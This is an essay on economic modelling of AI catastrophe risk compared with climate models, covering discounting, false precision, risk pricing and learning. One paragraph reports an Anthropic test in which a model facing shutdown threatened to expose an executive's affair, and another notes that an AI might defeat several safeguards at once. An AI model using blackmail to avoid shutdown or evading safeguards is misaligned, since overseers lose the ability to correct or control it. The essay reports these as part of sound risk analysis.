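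Some unknown relationships matter less. Gan also asks when a company should begin a 12-month pause for safety research. If the research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, the best time to begin is immediately. If its productivity triples as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time is about nine months later. Even then, pausing immediately cuts the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 points for pausing at the best time. Modellers should test several forms of an uncertain relationship and report how much a policy loses if the assumed form is wrong.

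AI catastrophe models can also fairly be criticized for false precision. Leigh, a minister, said in a speech that spending in Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" was above 8% of GDP. That figure is Jones's average over random draws, not his baseline, and Leigh did not mention that the ranges behind it were made up.

Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* gives the usual defence that an estimate of the cost of climate tipping points, though "somewhat faux-precise", is better than no estimate. That is reasonable when the alternative is to count the damage as zero, but it is a weaker reason to report precise figures, since modellers can report their results in less precise forms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that places AI risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind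 each one. Modellers can also report a break-even value. For Jones's corrected model, "spend something if the risk is above about 2.4%" is more informative than an exact budget, because readers can compare the threshold with their own estimate of the risk.

Critics also say that the results of climate models depend mostly on a few assumptions. The same is true of AI models, but I would not count it as a separate fault, because any reasonable model of this problem will depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe, the effectiveness of prevention and the value of the lives at stake. Readers need to be able to see this dependence, which is easier in the AI models because they are so much smaller than DICE and PAGE. Jones's whole argument fits in one equation, which makes the apparent mistake in its units fairly easy to find.

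### Where the comparison breaks

There is no evidence on the chance that AI escapes human control comparable to the evidence on climate sensitivity. Lashkari makes this point in his discussion of Jones's paper, noting that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes. He adds that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, far less than Jones's baseline for AI. The gap does not show which figure is wrong, because current climate spending may be too low.

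Some researchers look to engineering for a precedent instead. In 1975 a US study of nuclear reactors estimated the probability of a meltdown by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to one. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from it but warn that the method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

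Combining the probabilities is also harder. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But an AI system that can defeat one might well defeat the others, so the chance that all three fail could be close to 1 in 100. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which surveys five industries including nuclear power and aviation, calls for better methods for modeling tail risks and dependencies like this one.

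AI researchers can test the same system thousands of times, an advantage over climate scientists, who cannot experiment on copies of the Earth. Leigh describes a simulation by Anthropic in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threatened to expose the affair. Such tests provide evidence about behaviour, but nobody has yet established how to convert their results into a probability of catastrophe outside the laboratory.

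#### No equivalent of a tonne

A price per tonne of CO2 is possible because each tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, and a power station's operator can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a price on a small probability of extinction. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost about $3.4 billion, counting only American lives. But no instrument can measure how much a new AI system adds to the risk.

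Computing power is easier to measure, and Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. However, the same chip can serve customers, train a more dangerous system or help make one safer, so a tax per chip would be a poor substitute for a price on risk. The AI Futures Project instead proposes limiting risk directly, for example to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would have to judge whether a company was within the limit, so the policy would again depend on expert judgement.

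#### A fixed loss with an unknown probability

In climate models, the size of the damage is the great unknown. Economic models of extinction usually fix the loss and leave its probability uncertain. Leigh writes total welfare as

$$W=E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate on welfare, $u(c_t)$ is welfare from consumption in year $t$, and $S_t$ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. If the future has a finite value, extinction cannot cost more than that value, and its probability cannot exceed 100%. The expected loss is therefore finite, unlike the one in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

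The expected loss from AI catastrophe depends on the assumed extinction probability, much as climate losses in DICE depend on the damage function. Jones values a remaining life at 180 years of consumption before discounting. The expected loss per person is therefore 0.7 years of consumption at the superforecasters' median extinction risk of 0.38%, and 5.4 years at the AI experts' 3%.

However, the limit on the loss depends on an ethical choice. Leigh cites an estimate that a billion billion people could live in the future for every person who has lived so far. If they all count equally, the loss is still finite but so large that even a tiny probability of extinction would outweigh almost everything else. A modeller who finds that unacceptable has to choose a cap on the loss, as Weitzman did.

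Leigh also argues that uncertainty about the probability is itself a reason to spend more on prevention. In Jones's model, only the average probability matters, so this uncertainty justifies more spending only if the planner is averse to ambiguity or the estimates tend to be too low. Leigh suggests the estimates may be too low, because some of the worst dangers could be ones nobody has yet imagined.

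#### Discounting when the danger is near

The Stern dispute was so fierce because most climate damage is a long way off. If an AI catastrophe is only a decade away, the choice between Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and Weitzman's 6% makes much less difference to a loss on that date. The table uses continuous compounding:

| Loss | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
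| $1,000 in 100 years | $247 | $2.50 | 100 |
| $1,000 in 10 years | $869 | $549 | 1.6 |
| $1,000 a year for 40 years, starting in 10 years | $26,600 | $8,300 | 3.2 |
| $1,000 a year forever, starting in 10 years | $62,100 | $9,100 | 6.8 |

The last two rows represent extinction more closely, because extinction also destroys every later year. If only people alive today are counted, with perhaps 40 years left, the discount rate changes the loss by a factor of about three. Counting all future generations doubles that factor even without economic growth, and growth would increase it further.

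Leigh objects to applying ordinary discount rates to future lives. He points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. A model that leaves out future generations does not need to discount their lives, but it gives them no weight.

#### Learning without a second chance

People may learn about AI much faster than about the climate, because developers release new systems every few months, whereas the oceans delay warming for decades. *GATE* includes a simple version of this learning. Its planner starts with several possible curves for how much work AI can do at each level of computing power, drops any curve that the latest results contradict, and revises its investments. If three curves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, ruling out the last raises the others to 62.5% and 37.5%.

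That works for automation because every new system provides an observation. It works less well for catastrophe because the most informative observation could be a catastrophe that people can't recover from. Testing systems before release provides information while people can still act on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a 50% chance that a dangerous system, once released, causes a catastrophe before anyone can stop it. Releasing the system to find out whether it is dangerous carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Tests that catch 80% of dangerous systems before release reduce that risk to 1%.

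Economists disagree about what learning implies for how quickly society should adopt AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. The companion paper on computing power contrasts this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn by using the technology. This generally favours faster adoption. Gans's argument is more persuasive for harms that society can survive and correct. Leigh notes that even late action can limit many environmental harms, but that an abrupt extinction would leave no time to act.
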